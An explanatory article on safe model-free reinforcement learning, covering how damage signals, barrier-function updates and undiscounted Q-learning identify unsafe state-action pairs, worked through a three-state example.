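# Learning which state-action pairs are unsafe in model-free reinforcement learning

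## Unsafe state-action pairs and the signal that reveals them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain kinds of harm, such as driving a robot into a wall. This is hard partly because harm can occur many steps after the decision that led to it, and nothing unusual may have happened when the agent made that decision. Learning which state-action pairs are unsafe means tracing harm back to such decisions, each of which is a particular action in a particular situation. In the model-free case, the agent must do this without any description of how its environment works.

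### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the process is "Markov" because the current state and action are all one needs to predict what comes next. This matters for safety because if the state included only a robot's position, a robot creeping towards a wall and one hurtling towards it from the same spot would be in the same state.

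A policy, written π, assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent tries to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The Q-function scores pairs. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards; for the best possible policy, it shows directly which action to prefer in each state. Q-learning is a way of finding those scores from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry per pair, and after each transition it changes the entry for the pair it has just tried:

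Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If an entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 3, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, then the bracket comes to 3.7, and the entry moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 2.17. Murphy (2024) covers this rule and related ones in a chapter on value-based methods in *Reinforcement Learning*.

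The update does not use the transition probabilities P, so the method is model-free. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) describes model-free methods as those that do not use an explicit model of the transitions, whereas model-based methods learn one, or start with one, and plan with it. A model-free agent therefore cannot simulate a dangerous action and has to observe what the action does. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that without a model, some unsafe events during training are unavoidable, and the best one can do is limit their number.

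### The damage signal

To learn about harm, the agent needs some indication that it has occurred. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proposes adding a damage signal d to what the agent receives after each step. The signal is 1 if the transition violated a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. In the paper's test maze, d is 1 when the agent bumps into a wall.

Their formulation starts from a set of permitted triplets (s, a, s′) and defines damage as any transition outside that set. The 2021 work on limited exposure generalizes this by drawing next state, reward and damage from one joint distribution p(s′, r, d | s, a), so the same triplet can cause damage only some of the time.

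The single bit d doesn't measure how severe a harm is or warn that one is approaching. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) compare binary feedback with a richer signal that many methods from control theory start from, the signed distance between the current state and the region of failure. With d alone, an agent one step from disaster receives the same 0 as an agent in no danger, so it has to link transitions together to learn that harm is approaching.

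### Unsafe pairs and unsafe states

A pair (s, a) is unsafe if, once the agent has taken a in s, every later policy has a positive probability of damage. In symbols:

min over π of P( d = 1 at some step | start in s, take a, then follow π ) > 0

The minimum assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action, so any remaining chance of damage is due to the pair itself. The inequality holds however small that chance is. A state is unsafe when all its actions form unsafe pairs. A safe state may still have unsafe actions, such as stepping off the edge while standing safely on a cliff path.

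Castellano and colleagues distinguish unsafe pairs that can cause damage on the next transition from those that cause none themselves but lead, with positive probability, to an unsafe state. Their 2024 paper illustrates such a state with a car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so d has been 0 throughout, but it will reach the wall in about 22 milliseconds, too soon for braking or steering to prevent the crash.

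A state-action pair can be unsafe well before a crash. If a car's brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles an hour. A driver who is that far from an obstacle, with no room to swerve, and keeps up the speed for another moment has chosen an unsafe pair, even though there are still more than a hundred metres of clear road ahead.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) looks only one step ahead, labelling a pair unsafe exactly when the next state may be a violation. The paper calls this label conservative, which is true in one respect, because any chance of a violation in the next state is enough. However, the label misses violations that come later, so it would flag the car at one metre but not at 125 metres. A one-step label is adequate if the designer has already drawn the unsafe region widely enough to include every state from which a violation is unavoidable,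 but an agent that starts with only d has no such region.

The long-run definition can be stated recursively. A pair is unsafe if it can cause damage immediately or lead to a state where every action is unsafe, so unsafe pairs can be found by working backwards from the places where damage occurs. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) use the same construction for episodes of fixed length. Starting at the last step, they keep an action only if its cost is within a threshold and every state it can lead to has at least one kept action. Their threshold applies to the action's mean cost, so they may keep an action that occasionally does harm. If costs are 0 or 1 and the threshold is zero, their rule removes every action that has any chance of harm and agrees with the recursive definition.

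An agent that starts in a safe state and picks only safe state-action pairs will never suffer damage, because each safe pair leads only to states that have another safe pair. A table that marks each pair as safe or unsafe, which Castellano and colleagues call a barrier function, therefore describes every safe policy.

### Probability one against expected cost

The definition is based on a strict constraint that the agent must have zero probability of ever suffering damage during a trajectory.

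Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a softer limit. The agent receives a reward and incurs a cost at each step, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, and its main advantage. One can add the constraint to the objective as a weighted penalty and adjust the weight during learning, and solving this penalised problem solves the original one if at least one strictly safe policy exists.

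A limit on expected damage can allow actions that occasionally cause damage. If an agent takes an action once per episode and that action causes damage once in 10,000 tries, the expected damage is 0.0001 per episode, which is below any threshold a designer is likely to set. Yet the chance of at least one accident over 10,000 episodes is about 63%. The probability-one constraint rules out the action, however high its reward.

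Several recent papers that use expected costs acknowledge this limitation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint does not guarantee a low cost on every trajectory that occurs, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *SB-TRPO* (2025) goes further and calls a positive cost threshold misaligned with the true objective when violations are unacceptable.

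A policy can meet a limit on average damage even though the damage varies widely between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a toy problem. The agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage and returns it to the same state, or go right, which ends the episode. If average damage is limited to c units per episode, the best policy goes left each time with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5, direct calculation shows that one episode in six has no damage and roughly one in seven has more than ten units. By contrast, a policy with a hard cap of five units incurred five in every episode.

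A constraint on the expected total of d is equivalent to the strict constraint when its threshold is zero. Because d is never negative, that total can be zero only if damage has probability zero. The two constraints therefore differ only when the threshold is above zero.

A fair objection to the strict constraint is that outside a simulator hardly any action has exactly zero probability of harm, and a constraint that no policy can meet doesn't help in choosing one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes one intermediate approach, defining the costs so that a limit on their expected sum also approximately limits the probability that a trajectory ever becomes unsafe. The case for the strict version is partly practical. Castellano and colleagues argue, in the work on limited exposure, that finding the safe actions is a different and easier problem than finding the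 best one, because whether an action is safe is a logical question with a yes-or-no answer. A single damage event proves that a pair is unsafe, so there is no probability to estimate. However, a lack of damage events doesn't prove that a pair is safe. An action that causes damage on average once in 10,000 tries has about a 37% chance of causing none in its first 10,000.

### An example with three states

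Consider an environment with states 1, 2 and 3 and two actions, a and b, in each.

| Pair | What happens | Can it cause damage at once? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, a) | damage with probability 0.5; otherwise stays in 1 | yes | unsafe |
| (1, b) | damage with probability 0.5; otherwise stays in 1 | yes | unsafe |
| (2, a) | to 1 with probability 0.2; to 3 with probability 0.8 | no | unsafe |
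| (2, b) | to 1 | no | unsafe |
| (3, a) | stays in 3 | no | safe |
| (3, b) | to 2 | no | unsafe |

The pairs can be classified by working backwards from the possible damage. In state 1, either action can cause damage at once, so both pairs are unsafe, and so is the state, because the agent has no other action to choose. In state 2, neither action causes damage directly, but b always leads to state 1, and a leads there one time in five, which is enough to make it unsafe. Both pairs are therefore unsafe, and so is state 2. In state 3, b is unsafe because it leads to state 2, even though any possible damage is still two moves away. Action a keeps the agent in state 3 for ever, so (3, a) is the only safe pair of the six, and state 3 is a safe state with one unsafe action.

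A one-step label like the one in *SafeAdapt*, applied here to the chance of damage on the next transition, would identify the two unsafe pairs in state 1 but miss the other three.

Whether a pair is unsafe depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Replacing 0.2 with 0.001 would leave (2, a) unsafe, but replacing it with zero would make (2, a) safe, and therefore state 2 and (3, b) as well. An agent in state 2 should choose a, which leads to lasting safety four times in five, over b, which never does. But the definition has no degrees, so it classifies both pairs as unsafe and doesn't distinguish between them. Ranking them requires the probability of failure, which is a different quantity and takes more work to learn.

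### Why reward is not enough

An agent generally cannot work out which state-action pairs are unsafe from the rewards it receives at each step, because the same rewards can occur whether or not a pair is harmful. Zuo and colleagues demonstrate this with several versions of a small environment that share the same rewards and transition probabilities but have different costs, and therefore different sets of safe actions. An agent could not determine which version it was in from any amount of reward data.

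In the three-state example, suppose that the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it takes b in state 3 and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.9. The agent gets the highest expected return by taking b in state 3, then a in state 2, and repeating this for as long as a leads back to state 3. Let V be the value of state 3 under this policy, which equals Q(3, b). Taking b gives a reward of 1 immediately and returns the agent to state 3 two steps later with probability 0.8, so V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives V ≈ 2.84. Taking a in state 3 delays the same return by one step, so Q(3, a) = 0.9V ≈ 2.56. Q-learning would therefore settle on b, the unsafe action, and each trip through state 2 would carry a 20% risk of falling into state 1. The chance of avoiding state 1 for ten trips is about 11%.

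Suppose state 1 were instead a harmless parking bay that the agent cannot leave, with every other transition and all the rewards unchanged. All six state-action pairs would then be safe. State 1 still yields no reward, so its value is zero in both cases and every Q-value stays the same. Only d distinguishes the parking bay from a place of repeated damage.

A designer can write harm into the reward as a large penalty, but this requires a damage signal to detect the harm, and it then mixes that signal into an average. If the action fails once in 10,000 tries, a penalty of 100 lowers its expected reward by only 0.01. A reward-maximizing agent will still choose it over any alternative whose expected reward was more than 0.01 lower before the penalty.

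## Flagging unsafe pairs with the barrier update

Working backwards from damage is easy when the possible transitions are known, but a model-free agent has only the transitions it has tried. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues proposed a rule that turns those transitions into a table of labels. They supplied most of the proofs in their later work on limited exposure. The rule adds three numbers, each either 0 or minus infinity.

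### The barrier function

The method replaces the damage signal d with log(1 − d). When d is 0 this is log 1, which is 0. When d is 1 it is log 0, which the method takes to be −∞. Adding these terms along a trajectory gives 0 if damage never occurs and −∞ if it occurs even once, however many harmless steps come before or after. The barrier value of a pair under a policy π is the expected sum:

B^π(s, a) = E[ log(1 − d₁) + log(1 − d₂) + ⋯ | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

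The optimal barrier function B* is the best that any policy can achieve:

B*(s, a) = max over π of B^π(s, a)

The expectation B^π can only be 0 or −∞, never a value in between. If damage has probability p under π, the expectation is p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × 0, which is −∞ for every positive p. When p = 0, the formula contains 0 × (−∞), which has no obvious meaning. Castellano and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by giving each violation a finite penalty λ and letting λ grow without limit. The expected total is then −λ times the expected number of violations, which stays at 0 if that number is zero and otherwise falls to −∞.

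B^π(s, a) is therefore 0 exactly when π has no chance of causing damage after (s, a), and B*(s, a) is 0 exactly when this is true of at least one policy. So an entry of −∞ in B* marks an unsafe pair.

Taking the maximum over policies matters because a safe pair can have a barrier value of −∞ under a particular policy. In the three-state example, (3, a) has a barrier value of −∞ under a policy that always takes b, because after the first step the agent moves from state 3 to 2 to 1. Yet (3, a) is safe, since an agent that keeps taking a never leaves state 3. According to the 2020 paper, the barrier function of a poor policy can contain many entries of −∞ where B* has zeros.

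The sum has no discount factor, and adding one would change nothing because −∞ multiplied by 0.9 is still −∞. Possible damage a thousand steps away therefore counts as much as possible damage on the next step.

### The Bellman equation

Once the first transition has put the agent in a state s′, the best it can do is choose the best action there. B* therefore satisfies a Bellman equation, an equation that expresses the value of a pair through the values available one step later:

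B*(s, a) = E[ log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B*(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the signal d and next state s′ that can follow (s, a). Castellano and colleagues derive the equation from a standard theorem of dynamic programming by treating −log(1 − d) as a cost, which is 0 for a harmless step and infinite for a damaging one.

The equation resembles the one behind Q-learning, but its expectation acts as a minimum over the possible outcomes. Every term is 0 or −∞, so the right-hand side is −∞ if any possible outcome gives −∞, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of those outcomes therefore have no effect. Castellano and colleagues (2024) write the same relation with labels of 1 and 0 and interpret it as a logical OR of immediate and later failure.

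So the equation combines a maximum over actions, which the agent chooses, with a minimum over outcomes, which it does not.

### The update, term by term

A model-free agent cannot compute that minimum, because it does not know which outcomes are possible. It can, however, keep a record of the worst outcome so far. The agent begins with a table B that contains 0 for every pair. After each transition from s to s′ under action a, with signal d, it applies the barrier update:

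B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

The term log(1 − d) flags the pair, by setting its entry to −∞, if the transition has just caused damage.

The maximum over a′ accounts for future damage. It is −∞ only if every action in s′ is already flagged. In that case, the update flags (s, a) because it leads to a state with no safe action, even though d was 0.

The old entry B(s, a) on the right keeps each sample from overwriting the one before. Suppose (1, a) has caused damage and (1, b) has no flag yet. Without the old entry in the sum, the entry for (1, a) would return to 0 the next time that pair did no harm. Including it prevents this, because adding 0 to −∞ gives −∞.

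Because the sum is −∞ whenever any of its terms is −∞, a program can store one bit per pair and combine the three terms with a logical OR. The update doesn't use rewards, so an agent can run it alongside whatever method it uses to learn about reward.

In *Assured RL*, damage ends the episode by moving the agent to a terminal state. The state that follows damage doesn't affect the update, because log(1 − d) already makes the sum −∞.

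The 2020 paper by Castellano and colleagues mistakenly sets the damage indicator to 1 when the transition belongs to the permitted set, and it repeats the error in the proof of one theorem. The paper's formula for the probability of a violation and the term log(1 − d) both need 1 to mean damage, which is how the later paper defines it. An implementation that used the reversed definition would flag (3, a) after the first harmless step from that pair, but would not flag a pair when it led to a crash.

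### A run by hand

Suppose an agent in the three-state example has generative access, meaning it can sample a transition from any state-action pair without travelling to the state. The table below works through eleven such samples. The "Sum" column lists the old entry, log(1 − d), and the best entry in the next state, in that order.

| Step | Pair tried | Outcome | Sum | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
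| 1 | (2, b) | to 1, no damage | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, a) | stays in 1, no damage | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, a) | damage | 0 + (−∞) + 0 | −∞ |
| 4 | (2, b) | to 1, no damage | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, b) | damage | 0 + (−∞) + 0 | −∞ |
| 6 | (2, a) | to 3, no damage | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (2, b) | to 1, no damage | 0 + 0 + (−∞) | −∞ |
| 8 | (3, b) | to 2, no damage | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 9 | (2, a) | to 1, no damage | 0 + 0 + (−∞) | −∞ |
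| 10 | (3, b) | to 2, no damage | 0 + 0 + (−∞) | −∞ |
| 11 | (3, a) | stays in 3, no damage | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

At step 4, (1, a) is flagged but (1, b) is not, so the best entry in state 1 is still 0 and (2, b) also stays at 0. Step 5 flags (1, b), the last unflagged action in state 1. From then on, any transition into state 1 flags the pair that produced it, so (2, b) is flagged at step 7 although no damage occurs on that step. The pairs (2, a) and (3, b) are also flagged without damage, at steps 9 and 10, so only two of the five flags came from damage itself.

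At step 6, action a led to state 3, as it does four times in five, and the agent learned nothing. If the agent had stopped after step 8, its table would still have listed (2, a) and (3, b) as usable. The table equaled B* by step 10, and step 11 left it unchanged. The best entry in state 3 was then the entry for (3, a) itself, so that entry would stay at 0 however often the agent repeated the action.

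The transitions at steps 1 and 7 are identical, but only the one at step 7 produces a flag. An agent could avoid having to repeat transitions by storing them and reapplying the update to them whenever a new flag appears. This is valid because a recorded transition still proves that its outcome is possible. Five transitions would then be enough, in any order: a damaging one for each action in state 1, one from each action in state 2 to state 1, and one from (3, b) to state 2.

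Castellano and colleagues describe the backward spread by sorting unsafe states into layers. The first layer contains the states where every action can cause damage immediately, which in this example is state 1. Each later layer contains the remaining states where every action has some chance of leading to an earlier layer. State 2 forms the second layer. The lag, L, is the number of layers, so L is 2 here. A larger lag raises their bound on the number of samples.

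Read literally, the definition misses one kind of unsafe state. Suppose a state has only two actions. One can cause damage at once but otherwise leads somewhere safe, and the other leads to the first layer without causing damage. This state belongs to neither the first layer nor the second, because each layer requires every action to be unsafe in the same way. The definition should instead let each action qualify if it can cause damage at once or leads to an earlier layer. The barrier update already checks for both, so it needs no change.

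### Final flags and one-sided errors

The update can only add 0 or −∞ to an entry, so each entry can change at most once, from 0 to −∞. With |S| states and |A| actions, the table can change at most |S| × |A| times. An agent has no reason to try a flagged pair again, and the algorithm in the work on limited exposure samples only from unflagged pairs.

The barrier update needs no learning rate because it doesn't estimate an average. With any rate η between 0 and 1, a bad outcome would change an entry of 0 to (1 − η) × 0 + η × (−∞), which is always −∞. Q-learning needs a rate because it estimates an average from noisy samples of the reward and next state. Its convergence proof requires the rate to shrink, but slowly enough that the rates still add up to infinity.

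If the damage signal is truthful, the update also never flags a safe pair. Suppose it did, and let (s, a) be the first safe pair it flagged. Either the transition caused damage, or every action in the next state s′ was already flagged. A safe pair has no chance of causing damage, so every action in s′ must have been flagged. But because (s, a) is safe, s′ has at least one safe action, and flagging that action would have been an earlier false flag, which contradicts (s, a) being the first.

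The proof assumes nothing about how the transitions were collected. They could come from random trials, an agent pursuing reward, or the logs of a human driver, so long as the signal is correct and the states are the same. The table therefore always satisfies B(s, a) ≥ B*(s, a), which means that some unsafe pairs may be unflagged, but a safe pair is never flagged.

If the agent keeps trying every unflagged pair, the missing flags eventually appear. The table can change only finitely many times, so at some point it stops changing. After that, no unflagged pair can cause damage or lead to a state whose actions are all flagged, because any pair that could do either would eventually do it and get a flag. An agent that takes only unflagged actions therefore always has another one available and never suffers damage. So all the unflagged pairs are safe, and the table equals B*.

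Until then, a 0 may only mean that the agent has not yet seen the unsafe outcome. Suppose that (2, a) led to state 1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.2. After flagging state 1, the agent would need an average of 1,000 tries of (2, a) to flag that pair, instead of five. Meanwhile, state 2 and (3, b), which leads to it, would both appear safe.

The table errs toward being too permissive, although most engineers would rather have one that is too strict. But an agent that knew nothing else about its environment and waited for proof of safety would never act. The permissive table also never excludes a safe policy, so no reward available to safe policies is lost. Zuo and colleagues' 2026 algorithm for noisy costs errs in the same direction. It judges actions by lower confidence bounds on their costs and by the next states it has observed. Its candidate sets keep every safe action with high probability,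 whereas the barrier update does so with certainty.

The guarantee applies to the states in the table, which may be coarser than the states of the world. In a simulation from their work on limited exposure, Castellano and colleagues trained a robot to avoid the outer walls of a square arena and a central obstacle. They divided the arena into 21 by 21 cells and used eight values for the robot's heading and eight for its actions, which makes 28,224 state-action pairs. The arena's sides are five metres long, so each cell is about 24 centimetres wide.

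An action may crash the robot into the wall from one edge of such a cell but not from the other, and a single crash flags the action as unsafe for the whole cell. The table can then flag actions that are safe from the robot's exact position, and this error can spread backwards to other cells. Coarse cells may partly explain why the robot that used the learned barrier kept further from the obstacle than an ordinary Q-learning agent did.

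### The solution in which everything is unsafe

B* solves the Bellman equation, but so does a table with −∞ in every entry, which marks every pair as unsafe. The best entry in any next state is then −∞, so both sides of the equation are −∞ for every pair. This table is a spurious fixed point, meaning a solution that is not the true answer.

In the three-state example, working backwards from state 1 forces five of the six entries to be −∞ in any solution. For the remaining pair, (3, a), the equation is

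B(3, a) = max( B(3, a), −∞ )

and this holds whether B(3, a) is 0 or −∞. The equation relates only one step to the next. "Safe now because safe next time" and "unsafe now because unsafe next time" are equally consistent with it.

Ordinary Q-learning avoids this problem by discounting. Its Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables multiplies the distance between them by at most γ < 1, so the Bellman equation cannot have two solutions. The barrier update is not a contraction, because applying it to either of the two solutions above leaves that solution unchanged.

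Some environments have less extreme wrong solutions. If the example also had a state 4 that the agent could neither enter nor leave, and where both actions were harmless, the equation would have four solutions. Both actions in state 4 could share either label, and (3, a) could independently take either label. In 2024, Castellano and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, where each action has only one outcome, every solution except the one that labels everything unsafe marks out a region where the agent can avoid failure for ever. They also proved that no trajectory can enter this region from outside.

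When transitions are random rather than deterministic, an agent can enter a safe state from an unsafe one. In the three-state example, the correct table marks only state 3 as safe, yet an agent in unsafe state 2 reaches it with probability 4/5 by taking action a.

Extra solutions of this kind are a long-standing problem in dynamic programming. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) notes that when costs are never negative, Bellman's equation may have solutions larger than the true one. Value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly, does not converge to the true solution if it starts from one of these. With −log(1 − d) as the cost, a larger solution is a table with more flags than the true one.

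Starting from all zeros avoids the problem. The table begins with no flags and, by the proof above, never acquires a false one, so it cannot end up with more flags than B* and reaches the solution with the fewest. Castellano and colleagues proved a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* for a table of how much damage the agent must be prepared to tolerate after each pair. Adding the same whole number to every entry of a solution to that problem gives another solution, but repeatedly applying the update from all zeros converges to the smallest, which is the correct one.

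Labelling every pair unsafe at the start and letting experience clear the safe ones would fail, because no update can raise an entry from −∞ to 0. Dropping the old entry from the update would not help, because the best entry in the next state would still be −∞ however often the agent took a in state 3 without harm. To clear a pair, the agent would need outside knowledge that some state or action is safe. In the 2024 paper, Castellano and colleagues supply such knowledge when they train a neural network on this equation, because they found that it helps keep the network from labelling everything unsafe.

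A false alarm can do the same damage to a table that started correctly. At the end of the run above, (3, a) is the only pair still at 0. If a faulty sensor reports d = 1 once when the agent takes action a in state 3, every entry becomes −∞, and no later reading can undo it.

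## Estimating the chance of failure by Q-learning

To rank unsafe pairs such as (2, a) and (2, b) in the three-state example, an agent has to learn a number for each pair instead of a flag. Let q(s, a) be the smallest probability of ever suffering damage that any policy can achieve if the agent takes a in s. A pair is unsafe exactly when its q is above zero. Q-learning can estimate q from the same kind of transitions and the same signal d, but it needs many more transitions than learning the flags does.

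### An equation for the chance of failure

*Assured RL* contains the equation for a fixed policy. Castellano and colleagues write q^π(s, a) for the probability that damage occurs at some step after (s, a) under π, and prove that

q^π(s, a) = E[ d + q^π(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action that π picks in s′. The proof relies on the paper's assumption that damage ends the episode. An episode then contains at most one damage event, so the expected number of events equals the probability of having one. Without that assumption the sum would count repeats. If an agent stayed in state 1 for ever and suffered damage on half its steps, the expected total would be infinite, which is no use as a probability.

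Two changes turn this into an equation for q. Multiplying the future term by (1 − d) removes it whenever damage has just occurred, so the equation no longer needs a special terminal state. And because q assumes the safest possible behaviour after the first action, the smallest value in s′ replaces the value of whatever π would have chosen:

q(s, a) = E[ d + (1 − d) min over a′ of q(s′, a′) ]

In state 1, both actions have the same outcomes, so they have the same value, m. Each causes damage half the time and otherwise returns the agent to state 1, so m = 0.5 + 0.5m, which gives m = 1. Damage is eventually certain because the agent can't leave. Action b in state 2 always leads to state 1, so q(2, b) is also 1. An agent that keeps taking a in state 3 never suffers damage, so q(3, a) = 0. Therefore q(2, a) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and q(3, b) is also 0.2 because b leads to state 2, where a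 is the better choice.

Each of these values applies when the agent takes one action and then behaves as carefully as possible. The reward-seeking policy described earlier, which alternates between b in state 3 and a in state 2, never takes an action with a q above 0.2. But it eventually reaches state 1 with probability one, because it repeats the same risk on every trip.

### The update, and how it matches the barrier

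Replacing the expectation with one observed transition gives a Q-learning update:

q(s, a) ← (1 − η) q(s, a) + η [ d + (1 − d) min over a′ of q(s′, a′) ]

This is the ordinary Q-learning rule with a reward of −1 for damage, no discount and an episode that ends at damage, but with the signs reversed and a minimum in place of the maximum. The table below shows the estimates it produces from the eleven samples in the earlier run by hand, starting from zeros with η = 0.5.

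| Pair | Entry after eleven samples | True q | Step of first positive entry | Step of barrier flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, a) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, b) | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, a) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 9 | 9 |
| (2, b) | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| (3, a) | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| (3, b) | 0.125 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

The estimates of q are still poor. In particular, (2, a) and (2, b) have the same value, though we learned q to tell them apart. But each entry became positive on the same step that the barrier update flagged its pair.

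This is no accident of the example. Suppose that both tables start from zeros and receive the same transitions in the same order, and that every learning rate is strictly between 0 and 1. Then, after every step, the positive entries in q are exactly the flagged entries in B. At the start there are none of either. Suppose the match holds before some step. The right-hand side of the update for q adds up quantities that are never negative, so the new entry is positive if and only if at least one of these is true:

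- the old entry was positive, which means the pair already had a flag;
- d was 1;
- every entry in s′ was positive, which means that every action there already had a flag.

Those are also the conditions under which the barrier update produces −∞, so the match still holds after the step.

*Assured RL* proves that, for the true values of a fixed policy, q^π is zero exactly when B^π is zero. The argument above extends this result to the tables an agent has while it is still learning.

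A learning rate of 1 would break the estimate because each new target would replace the old entry. If a harmless try of (1, a) followed a damaging one while the entry for (1, b) was still 0, the entry for (1, a) would drop back to 0. A rate of 1 does no harm on the first try of a pair, since the old entry is 0 and replacing it loses no information.

So the table for q has the same guarantees as the barrier table. The entry for a safe pair stays at exactly 0, and to find out which pairs are unsafe, an agent can check for positive entries without collecting any extra samples. Learning the size of the positive entries takes longer. The match between the tables assumes exact arithmetic. With η = 0.1, the first positive entry for (3, b) in this run would have been 0.001, and each further step back from the damage multiplies the first entry by at most another tenth. In a long enough chain, the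 entry would round to zero on a computer, so it is safer to store the unsafe flag as a separate bit.

### Convergence without a discount

For the entries to approach the true probabilities, the agent must try every pair infinitely often, and the learning rates η₁, η₂, … on successive tries of each pair must satisfy

η₁ + η₂ + ⋯ = ∞  and  η₁² + η₂² + ⋯ < ∞

The first sum ensures that an entry can move far enough to correct any initial error. The second makes the rates shrink fast enough for the noise from individual samples to die out. A rate of 1/(n + 1) on the nth try of a pair meets both conditions. A constant rate does not meet the second, and with η fixed at 0.1 the entry for (2, a) would keep fluctuating around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

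The requirement to keep trying every pair is a problem for an agent meant to avoid harm. If the agent stops trying a pair once its entry is positive, as the barrier algorithm does, the entry stops changing. In the run above, (3, b) would stay at 0.125. Poor coverage of bad states can also make a learned policy fail. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports planning policies that failed on instances with more objects than the training instances. When the researchers replaced the learned value estimates with exact ones, which is feasible only for small problems, the policy solved every test instance. They suggest that their original algorithms had not sampled dead-end states often enough.

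In ordinary Q-learning, these conditions are enough because the discount guarantees a single solution. The equation for q has no discount, and whenever the agent can stay safe by going round a loop it has many solutions. In the example, suppose that (3, a) had some value x between 0 and 1. Its equation is

q(3, a) = min( q(3, a), q(3, b) )

which holds for any x that is no larger than q(3, b). The other equations give q(2, a) = q(3, b) = 0.2 + 0.8x, and this is never smaller than x. Every x from 0 to 1 therefore gives a solution. The correct one has x = 0. With x = 0.5 the two other entries are 0.6, and with x = 1 every entry in the table is 1, which is the numerical version of the spurious fixed point that flags everything. The barrier equation had two solutions for this example, and this one has a continuum.

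*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) formally defines such a loop, called an end component. Among other requirements, the chosen actions must never lead out of the chosen set of states. State 3 with action a is the smallest possible end component. Counting endless loops as safe is also standard when the possible transitions are known in advance. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026), a state has value 0 exactly when some policy is certain to avoid failure from there, whether by stopping at a harmless terminal state or by cycling forever. All other states have value 1, so this value corresponds to the barrier flag rather than to q, and state 2 would get a 1.

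Starting from zeros rules out the extra solutions. Safe pairs keep an entry of exactly 0, so reaching a safe state always contributes 0 to the target, as if the episode had ended there without harm. For the unsafe states, no policy can have a positive chance of staying among them for ever without damage. If one did, it would eventually settle into a harmless loop, and the states in that loop would be safe. So under every policy the agent eventually suffers damage or reaches a safe state, with probability one. By a standard result in dynamic programming, the Bellman update for such problems is a contraction when distances are suitably weighted, and under the two conditions above Q-learning converges to the only solution.

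Any other start can cause permanent errors. If every entry began at 0.5, q(3, a) would stay at 0.5 however often the agent took a without harm, because its target would always be 0.5. A false damage reading has a similar effect. With η = 0.1 and a correct table, one such reading raises q(3, a) to 0.1, and the target for a harmless repeat is then min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1. The effect is milder than in the barrier table, where the same reading flags everything, but repeating the action doesn't correct it either.

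Adding a discount to the target would make the solution unique, whatever the initial values, and neural versions often use one. But the entries would then no longer be probabilities. With γ = 0.9, q(3, b) is about 0.15 instead of 0.2, and the underestimate grows with the number of steps to the damage.

### Dead-ends and capped actions

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) used this quantity before *Assured RL* did, mainly to make exploration faster. It calls a state a dead-end if every trajectory from it reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1. This is stricter than being unsafe, since a dead-end needs q = 1 for every action and an unsafe state only needs q > 0. In the example, state 1 is a dead-end, while state 2 is unsafe but not a dead-end, because action a can still avoid failure.

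Dead-ends waste training time because the agent may go on acting long after failure is inevitable. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application on the method, gives the example of a video game that plays an animation of random length after the player falls off a bridge. The agent gets an undiscounted reward of −1 for entering an undesired terminal state and 0 otherwise, so the learned value is −q. The table starts with all zeros, which the inventors call a "presumption of innocence".

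The method then limits how often the agent may choose each action:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − q(s, a)

If an action leads to a dead-end or to immediate failure with probability 0.8, its q is at least 0.8, and the agent may choose it at most a fifth of the time. Its q can be higher than 0.8 because it also includes later failures that happen even when the agent makes the best possible choices.

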